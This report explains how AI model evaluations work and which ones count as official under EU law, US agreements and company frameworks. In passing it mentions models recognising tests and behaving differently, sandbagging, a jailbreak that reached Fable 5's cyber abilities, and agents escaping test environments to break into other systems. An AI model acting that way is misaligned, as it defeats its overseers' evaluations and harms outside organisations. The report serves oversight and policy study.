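# Which AI model evaluations count as official, and what records they need

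## What model evaluations are and which decisions rest on them

A model evaluation is a test in which a person or program gives an artificial intelligence (AI) model an input, such as an exam question or faulty software to repair, and scores the response. Most publicly discussed evaluations concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models now work as agents, using tools and carrying out tasks with many steps without a person directing each one. Developers test their own models before release. Government institutes, universities, non-profit groups and customers also test them, and the results influence decisions about who may use a model and on what terms.

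According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, some evaluators want to know what a system can do, some look for problematic behaviour such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, and some assess the developer's safety procedures rather than the model itself. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists common evaluation methods, including benchmarks (fixed sets of questions and answers), red teaming (deliberate attempts to find holes in a model's safeguards) and custom experiments on particular risks. It says there are hundreds of methods, if not thousands, many of them unpublished.

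### From task set to reported score

The designers of an evaluation want to know something they cannot observe directly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) calls this a construct, and gives the ability to do mathematics as an example. Researchers can only give a model a task that draws on that ability, such as multiplying three-digit whole numbers, and see how well it does.

The designers write a set of tasks, each with defined inputs and a criterion for success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, proposes that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. Tasks often fall short of that standard. In one typical fault, found by an audit of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of technical jobs such as building an operating-system kernel, a task asks for a script without saying where to save it,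 but the automatic check looks in one particular place, so a competent agent can fail. If a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic's engineers treat this as a likely sign that the task is broken.

The tasks then go into a harness, the software that presents them to the model, gives it tools and scores the result. (Some engineers call the part that lets the model use tools an "agent harness" or "scaffold".) The harness affects the score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats prompt wording and technical settings as part of what an evaluation measures, and warns that a failure may come from a broken harness rather than a lack of ability.

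Before starting, the tester has to choose a snapshot, which is a saved version of the model that no longer changes. Developers keep training and adjusting their models, so a single product name can cover several snapshots. The tester also has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability through better prompts, more tools, more computing time or extra training. A model that fails when given only a question may succeed with a code interpreter and an hour to work. A low score can therefore result from either a weak model or too little elicitation. The difference matters for safety decisions because a determined user may try harder than the tester did.

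A run is one execution of the evaluation on one model in one configuration. Within a run, the model may attempt each task several times, because the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that the model succeeds at least once in k attempts, from pass^k, the chance that it succeeds on all k. If a model succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.25³), but only about a 42% chance of succeeding on all three (0.75³). Pass@k is probably the better measure for someone worried about cyberattacks, because an attacker can keep trying. A company that wants an agent to handle refunds will care more about pass^k.

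As the run proceeds, the harness saves a run record (also called an evaluation log), which is everything saved about the run, including its configuration, inputs, outputs, scores, errors and times. The transcript is the part of this record that shows step by step what the model received, wrote and did. A transcript does not always show whether the model succeeded. For example, an agent may end by telling the customer that it has booked the flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic's guide therefore separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the actual state of things at the end of the run.

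Testers then need a way to grade each attempt. A short program is fast and consistent, but it tends to reject correct answers in an unexpected form. A second language model working from a written rubric handles open-ended answers better, but its grades vary, and testers have to calibrate it against human judges. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive.

The harness combines the verdicts into a score. The developer of a major model usually reports that score in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. NPR notes that system cards can give little detail about how the developer arrived at the numbers. A card may give a percentage without indicating how many attempts the model had or how much elicitation went into the result.

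### Who acts on the results

The developer is usually the first to act on evaluation results. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing and fixing that leads up to the release decision. If a model is very capable at hacking or biology, the company may train it to refuse certain requests from the general public. If the model misbehaves, the company may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its own safety criteria, and released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November 2026, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Google restricted the release of Gemini 4 Argon in September, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

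Some of these decisions don't follow from a test result. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, it also delayed training of its next model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that delay proactive and said no particular risk had prompted it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

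Governments also act on evaluations. In the summer of 2026, a regulator restricted a model, obtained changes to it and then cleared it. Anthropic had released two versions of its strongest model, Mythos 5 for selected users and Fable 5, which was meant for everyone. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Amazon then reported that it had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, that reached Fable 5's cyber abilities. The report alarmed the Trump administration, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. The government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and on 12 June the company announced that it had switched both models off for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

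Restoring access took a little over two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department first sent a letter letting a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, while keeping the restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a filter that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* states that the classifier worked against the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the new safeguards. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

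The two sides never agreed on what Amazon's test showed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* described a workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work and that several existing models, some of them weaker, could find the same software flaws. An Amazon spokesperson told Fox Business that the company does not share details of its discussions with governments, so outsiders have little evidence for checking either account.

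Since June 2026, the United States has also had a voluntary review in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Neither side has to publish the results or even confirm that a review took place (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Buyers are in a weaker position because they often depend on figures from the seller. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that benchmark scores appear in marketing material and procurement guidelines, although fixed question sets are poorly suited to predicting how a system will perform in use. Sellers may even try to stop buyers from testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that nearly accepted a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the AI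 platform it was acquiring, until last-minute negotiations removed the clause. A US federal agency could hardly have signed such a licence, because government rules require agencies to test high-impact AI before deploying it and to ensure that their contracts allow them to do so.

### What "official" means

The field has no settled definition of an official evaluation. In this report, an evaluation is official if a law, a code, an agreement or a company's own framework designates it as evidence for a stated decision. All other evaluations are unofficial, regardless of who conducts them or how good they are. European Union law, other governments and companies each designate official evaluations differently.

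Under this definition, a test is official only for a particular decision. A benchmark that a company's framework names as grounds for restricting a model is not official when a hospital consults it to choose a supplier. Unofficial tests can still have large effects. Amazon's test of Fable 5 took two models off the market for more than two weeks, but it appears to have been unofficial, since no public account mentions a rule that had named it in advance as grounds for export controls.

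### Four properties that people confuse

An evaluation is official when someone with the power to decide has agreed to count its result. Three other properties affect the value of that result: the independence of the tester, the completeness of the record, and validity, which is whether the test measures what it claims to measure. A test can have any of these four properties without the others, so official status does not guarantee quality.

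The US government's own review has official status but no outside check. Under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside technical experts to catch errors. The agency's independence from the developers does have some value.

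Independence comes in degrees, and evaluators are fairly open about this. METR, a prominent evaluation non-profit, has disclosed that its free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, though it takes no other payment from them, NPR reports. The consulting firm Accenture agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic while another part of its business was promoting Anthropic's products. Independent evaluators may also get too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of pre-release access to Astra but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

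An independent tester may also have to publish an incomplete account, even if it keeps a complete record. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, promising them "deep access" to its models and internal systems, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under Apollo's terms, set out in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

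Validity is the hardest of the four to establish. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, defines construct validity as the degree to which a score "provides evidence for making claims about the target phenomenon". For example, a bar examination may be a poor measure of a language model's legal reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly ignore this gap and report benchmark results as if a score and an ability were the same thing.

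A further worry is that recent models may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that the company is losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. But Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that evaluation results remain among the best evidence about the safety of these systems. That seems right, if only because the alternatives are mostly impressions and assurances.

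An evaluation can have a complete record and still give a misleading score of a model's ability. In a case from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 was given a benchmark task about booking a flight. It found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer, and the grader marked it as a failure. A full transcript would not correct that score, but without one, people would be unlikely to notice the problem.

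### An invented example: fifty cyber tasks

In this hypothetical example, a developer has a set of 50 cyber tasks, each of which asks a model to find a flaw in a piece of software and exploit it. If the model solves 10 or more, the developer's own safety rules say it must offer the model only to vetted customers; otherwise, it may release the model to everyone.

The evaluation is official because the company's framework names it and ties it to a decision. The developer is not an independent tester, because it is examining its own model and loses sales if the count reaches 10. Whether the record is complete depends on what the harness saves and what the company keeps. Whether the test is valid depends on how closely the 50 tasks resemble a real attacker's work, whatever the threshold.

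The developer's rules set the threshold at 10 tasks but don't specify which snapshot to test, how much elicitation to use, how many attempts to allow at each task, or how many runs to do. If the model solves nine tasks in one run and eleven in the next, the company has to choose which result to act on, and an outsider who sees only the system card may never learn that there were two runs.

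## How European Union law decides which evaluations count

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives official standing to some tests by developers and to tests by the European Commission, the Union's executive arm. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them and take the results into account before release. The Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts to test it, either to check that a developer is obeying the law or to investigate a danger. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the developers and would run the Commission's tests.

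The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

### The developer's own evaluations

Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. It doesn't specify how many runs to do or what to save from them. Most of the detail is in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow this chapter, and they warned that the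 computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

A company that signs the Code must write a framework that sorts models into measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what the models can do. The company evaluates its model and may proceed only if it decides the risks are acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, partly because its testers may have underestimated the model. Because the Code ties the tests to the decision to proceed, they are official evaluations in the sense used here. Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

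The Code sets a lower standard for the "lighter-touch" evaluations that signatories run under Measure 1.2. These tests are often automated and happen at set points in a model's life, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computing or when more users gain access. They need not meet the quality requirements in the Code's Appendix 3, so a benchmark score from halfway through training may come from a test that didn't meet them. A worrying result can lead the company to do a full risk assessment, which it must also do before release and after some later changes to the model, whatever the lighter-touch tests show. A lighter-touch test is therefore official evidence for deciding whether to investigate further, but it can't replace the full assessment required before release.

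The Code treats a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it scores no higher than an already assessed model on suitable lightweight benchmarks and the developer has no other reason to expect greater risk. The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. Poor elicitation would make this exemption easier to obtain by lowering the new model's scores. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide allowance for measurement error.

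### What Appendix 3 demands

Evaluations in the full assessment must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test setting and free of flaws in method. External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside that setting. Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

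The Code lists ways to show each of these. For internal validity, a developer might use large samples, repeat the evaluation under different conditions, keep test questions out of the training data, and inspect the transcripts. To show reproducibility, it might give the AI Office its test data and code, or have an independent group repeat the work. These are only examples, and the appendix sets no minimum sample size or number of runs.

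It is more definite about elicitation. The developer must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the chance of underestimating the model, including when the model hides its abilities during a test (sandbagging). At a minimum, testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and give it tools and supporting software equivalent to those it is expected to have in use. For instance, the hypothetical developer with 50 cyber tasks could not test its model with a bare prompt if it planned to sell the model as an agent that runs code.

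That developer would still have no rule for choosing between a run with nine solved tasks and a run with eleven. But it would have to report both if both were relevant to the risk, and the safety margin would make it hard to justify relying on the lower result.

Appendix 3 also requires developers to test whether their safeguards withstand jailbreaks and attempts to remove them by further training. The testing teams need suitable expertise, enough computing power to repeat runs, and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. For most risks and methods, the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of suitable testing time.

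Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. They must be financially and operationally independent of the developer and free to reach their own conclusions. If the developer looks early for qualified evaluators and finds none, it may go ahead without them, but it must count their absence as an extra source of uncertainty. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' runs without their permission. This protects the evaluators' test questions, but it can leave them with the only complete record of the runs.

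The AI Office has begun to work out who qualifies as an independent external evaluator. In July 2026 it showed specialists from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators' expertise and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, describes the proposal as the office's current view, which may change as the field develops.

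### What developers must report and keep

Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report for each model. The report must justify the decision to release the model and include all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks. For each evaluation, the signatory describes the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compares scores across model versions and, where possible, with human performance.

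Measure 7.3 of the European Commission's chapter also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs "from each relevant model evaluation", so a report on ten evaluations would contain at least 50 samples. A sample might be a short answer or everything an agent did on a task. The developer must add any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random selection later.

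Five samples are enough for a reader to see what a test looks like, but they are a weak check on its quality. Suppose the harness in the hypothetical cyber evaluation broke on five of the 50 tasks and the model attempted each task once. Five attempts drawn at random would include at least one of the broken tasks only about 42% of the time, compared with about 93% for 20 attempts. The developer also draws the samples itself, and the measure does not prescribe a method.

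The Model Report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version has to justify the release but doesn't have to contain the full evaluation results or the samples. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office receives them. The public may get only a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information.

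Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep a detailed description of the evaluations, "including their results and strategies", for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and to provide it to the AI Office on request. A description contains much less than a run record. Read literally, the measure would allow a company to describe a test carefully and then delete the transcripts. The duty to supply more samples on request gives the company a reason to keep its outputs, but the Code does not say for how long it must keep them.

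The Code is stricter about serious incidents. For at least five years, companies must keep documentation of all the relevant information they gather about an incident. The Code's recitals explain that such information is often scattered and may disappear before a company knows that anything has happened. Information about an evaluation could easily be scattered or lost too by the time its faults come to light a year later.

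The AI Act's rule on automatic logging concerns AI systems in use. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs help people trace how a system operated and notice when it becomes dangerous. Two draft standards also address logging: the European prEN 18229-1, which covers transparency and human oversight as well, and the international ISO/IEC 24970. An employer's recruitment software could meet all of these requirements even if the developer of the underlying model had kept no evaluation transcripts.

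### Developers that do not sign the Code

Article 55 binds every developer of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its chapters "another way". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

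A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. It doesn't have to supply five samples per evaluation or follow the Code's guidance on 20 business days, but it still has to describe its evaluation strategies and results in the technical documentation that the Act requires. Signing gives a company less freedom but a clearer idea of what will satisfy the Commission.

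This difference could matter most for outside testing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described using external experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the Act. But Article 55 does not mention external evaluators. The AI Office derives the requirement from the general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code states it explicitly. A developer that hasn't signed the Code might argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

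### Evaluations by the Commission

*Article 92* of the European Union's AI Act allows the Commission to run its own tests. After consulting a board of representatives from the member states, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check a developer's compliance if requests for information have not produced enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Developers that sign the Code are not exempt from these evaluations.

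*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure. The European Commission first adopts a decision that tells the developer what access to provide, by what technical means and by when. It can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, since a slow connection could make a large evaluation impossible.

The Commission's access to a model can go far beyond an ordinary customer's. It may ask to use the model through a programming interface or inside the company, and to examine its source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that host it. Testers may also need to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running. The Commission can request every level of access that the developer's own employees have, if this suits the purpose of the evaluation. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would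 track the test. Developers may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine under the Act's enforcement powers as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The Commission can choose outside experts through an open call, from a standing list, by appointing members of the scientific panel directly or through the EU's procurement procedures. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment, and the developer whose model they will test can object.

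Uuk (2026) argued in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that an earlier draft was weaker than comparable EU rules. He was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He pointed out that the European Medicines Agency does not accept experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the preceding three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations of interest covering five years.

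The Commission met some of these objections. Uuk had complained that experts did not have to declare conflicts of interest and had asked for a way to remove those whose independence was compromised. The final regulation requires the declarations and allows removal. It still doesn't specifically mention research funding or seats on advisory boards, and it doesn't stop an expert from joining an AI company soon after testing its model. A practical reason for some leniency is that few people can do this work, and many of them learned it at the companies concerned. Uuk himself proposed letting people with recent industry ties serve until August 2028.

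A developer can formally reply once the Commission has sent it preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. It has at least 21 days to do so in writing, with up to 50 pages of argument plus supporting evidence. It can ask to see the file and will receive the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts blacked out. Outside lawyers and technical experts whom it names in advance can see more, under terms that stop them from passing the material on. The European Commission's regulation grants these rights as part of the fining procedure, so a developer can't use them to see results while a test is under way, or after a test that leads to no such findings.

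If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show a breach of the Act, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens a case that could end in a fine. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

The regulation requires experts to protect the sensitive information they receive, but it does not list what they must record about a test run. A developer would need the record of a run to contest its score. The developer's right of access covers the documents that the findings cite, but not the Commission's internal documents. It is unclear whether a full set of transcripts would count as internal, and the developer's ability to challenge a result could depend on this.

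The final text also sets no fixed length for a test and leaves the time limit to each access decision. Uuk asked for evaluation periods that reflect a model's complexity and risk. He also asked for published summaries of the findings, but the text doesn't require them. It doesn't expressly adopt his request for access to model versions without safeguards, although employee-level access would probably include them.

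### What "appropriate" access means

The Code repeatedly requires developers to give evaluators "appropriate" or "adequate" access. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes". This definition gives developers little guidance on what access to provide.

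*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the term concrete. It surveys published evaluation reports and research, and proposes three access levels (AL) to match the three standards in the glossary.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, the model's written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards | System prompt, outline of sensitive topics in the training data, details of safeguards, brief assurances about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
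| AL2 | AL1, plus further training and the probabilities behind each output | AL1, plus internal test methods and operating settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | AL2, plus full access to the model's internal workings | AL2, plus full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

With AL1, evaluators mostly ask questions and read the answers, and they can cover only a small part of what a user might type. AL2 lets them train the model further on their own data, which may bring out an ability that prompting missed. They can also see how likely the model was to produce a given answer without sampling it thousands of times. AL3 lets them examine the internal signals that produce an answer and may help them detect sandbagging. Under this scheme, evaluators with access below AL3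 would not be guaranteed the transcripts from the developer's own tests.

Developers that give evaluators greater access have to assign staff to supervise the work, and an evaluator with output probabilities may be able to infer details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risks with confidentiality agreements and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's own servers. They consider AL2 clearly feasible today. AL3 is more speculative, because they found no case of outside evaluators having AL3 access to a model whose weights were not public.

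Charnock and colleagues present AL1 as the minimum under the Code for the most advanced models, but that seems too low for many full assessments. The Code's recitals state that appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art, the standard that the paper assigns to AL2. Appendix 3 requires state-of-the-art elicitation and mentions further training as one way to achieve it. An evaluator who can only send prompts would struggle to reach that standard. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that following best practice may not be enough to comply, and that their levels depend on what companies have made public.

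They are also stricter than the Code about time. They describe 20 business days as a requirement, whereas the Code gives it as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. In practice, evaluators have had far less time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had four days with Astra. During a longer test, however, the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators' version no longer matches the one it releases.

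The AI Office is still collecting views on closer forms of access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announced a workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The questions include what evaluators should be able to see, how long they should stay, what they may publish and when a company may remove material from their reports.

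### Use of the powers up to December 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler and 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the questions concerned security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

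The Commission then turned to incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, relaying Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reported that the Commission found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and demanded more. In early November it sent further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO reported that Virkkunen told journalists the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

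No public report shows that, by December 2026, the Commission had used its power to evaluate a model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that month that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission can test a model for compliance only when such requests have not yielded enough information, but it can test a model to investigate systemic risk without waiting for them.

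The Act may not cover models that are still being tested, which could limit what the Commission can examine. Stan reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Specialists cited by Hardwareluxx therefore doubted that the Act covered the incidents during testing. A Commission official said the Act could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents might also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the specialists are right, the Commission may have the least power over a model while its developer is still deciding whether to release it.

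## How other governments and AI companies give evaluations official standing

Outside the European Union, governments test AI models mostly with the developers' consent. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), although legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI-related bills by July 2026. Federal agencies rely on agreements and an executive order, and some states require developers to publish information about their tests. Companies decide most release questions under their own policies. The United Kingdom also tests by agreement, and Australia has proposed a law.

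A model can go through several of these routes before its release.

| Route | Who designates the test | Who runs it | Record required | Who sees the result | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | A Commerce Department centre and the developer | The centre, sometimes with other agencies | None made public | The government and the developer | None stated in public |
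| US federal framework | An executive order | Not public; the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) judges the result | Not public | The government; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Whether the model counts as "covered" |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, in a framework that the law requires | The developer, sometimes with outsiders | A published summary | The public, in summary | The developer's own release decision |
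| UK testing agreements | The AI Security Institute and the developer | The institute | None made public | The government and the developer; some findings appear in system cards | Fixes by the developer |
| Company frameworks | The developer | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses | Internal reports | Company leaders; the public sees a system card | Whether to release, and with what safeguards |

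### Testing agreements in the United States

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tested Fable 5's new safeguards, works through agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, which brought in every major American developer of advanced models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and by October 2026 had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

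The centre can test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

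NIST lists the purposes of the agreements as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements and helping the government understand what models can do. Deciding on a model's release is not a listed purpose. These evaluations are official only in a weak sense, because an agreement provides for them but no public document ties a result to a particular decision. The announcement also contains no rules on what the centre must record about a run or how long it must keep the record.

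Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline in June, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it attributed to a contest between presidential advisers and business leaders. The centre's later test of the new safeguards may have had more influence, since the government lifted the controls soon afterwards.

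The centre used to publish some of its assessments. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House also had it remove the May announcement of its new agreements. The centre continued to test models internally. In November it was still not publishing assessments, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

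By then the centre had no permanent head. The White House had forced out one director in April after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring more attention and money to the centre, whose budget is $10 million a year.

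### The unpublished federal framework

These changes come from Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told several departments to create a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. The departments also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who would receive it early.

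Under the order, developers provide the government with access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". News reports often describe the review as taking place up to 30 days before public release, but public release could come much later. Just Security noted that a model might stay with the government and a few favoured organisations indefinitely, and that the order doesn't settle whether the government's access ends after the 30 days.

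The test has official standing in deciding whether a model is covered and, as a consequence, whether the government helps choose its first users. The order gives the test no formal role in approving public release, and rules out reading the order's framework provisions as authority for a compulsory licence or permit.

Events soon made that assurance look doubtful. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly have refused the request two weeks after the government had used export controls against Anthropic. The centre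 is a strong critic of the administration, but its inference is reasonable, because a request is harder to refuse when a competitor has just lost its product. Still, both events came before the framework existed, so they are weak evidence of how it works now. In one of the framework's few publicly known uses, OpenAI submitted Astra in late summer. Altman called the process "productive", CBS News reported.

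The administration finished the framework around 1 August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on 1 September to enforce the request. The first response was 132 pages long. Officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In September the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the legal authority for it, the identities of the trusted partners, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse.

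On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found, despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did have to supply an index describing what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which covers 60 pages:

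- a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

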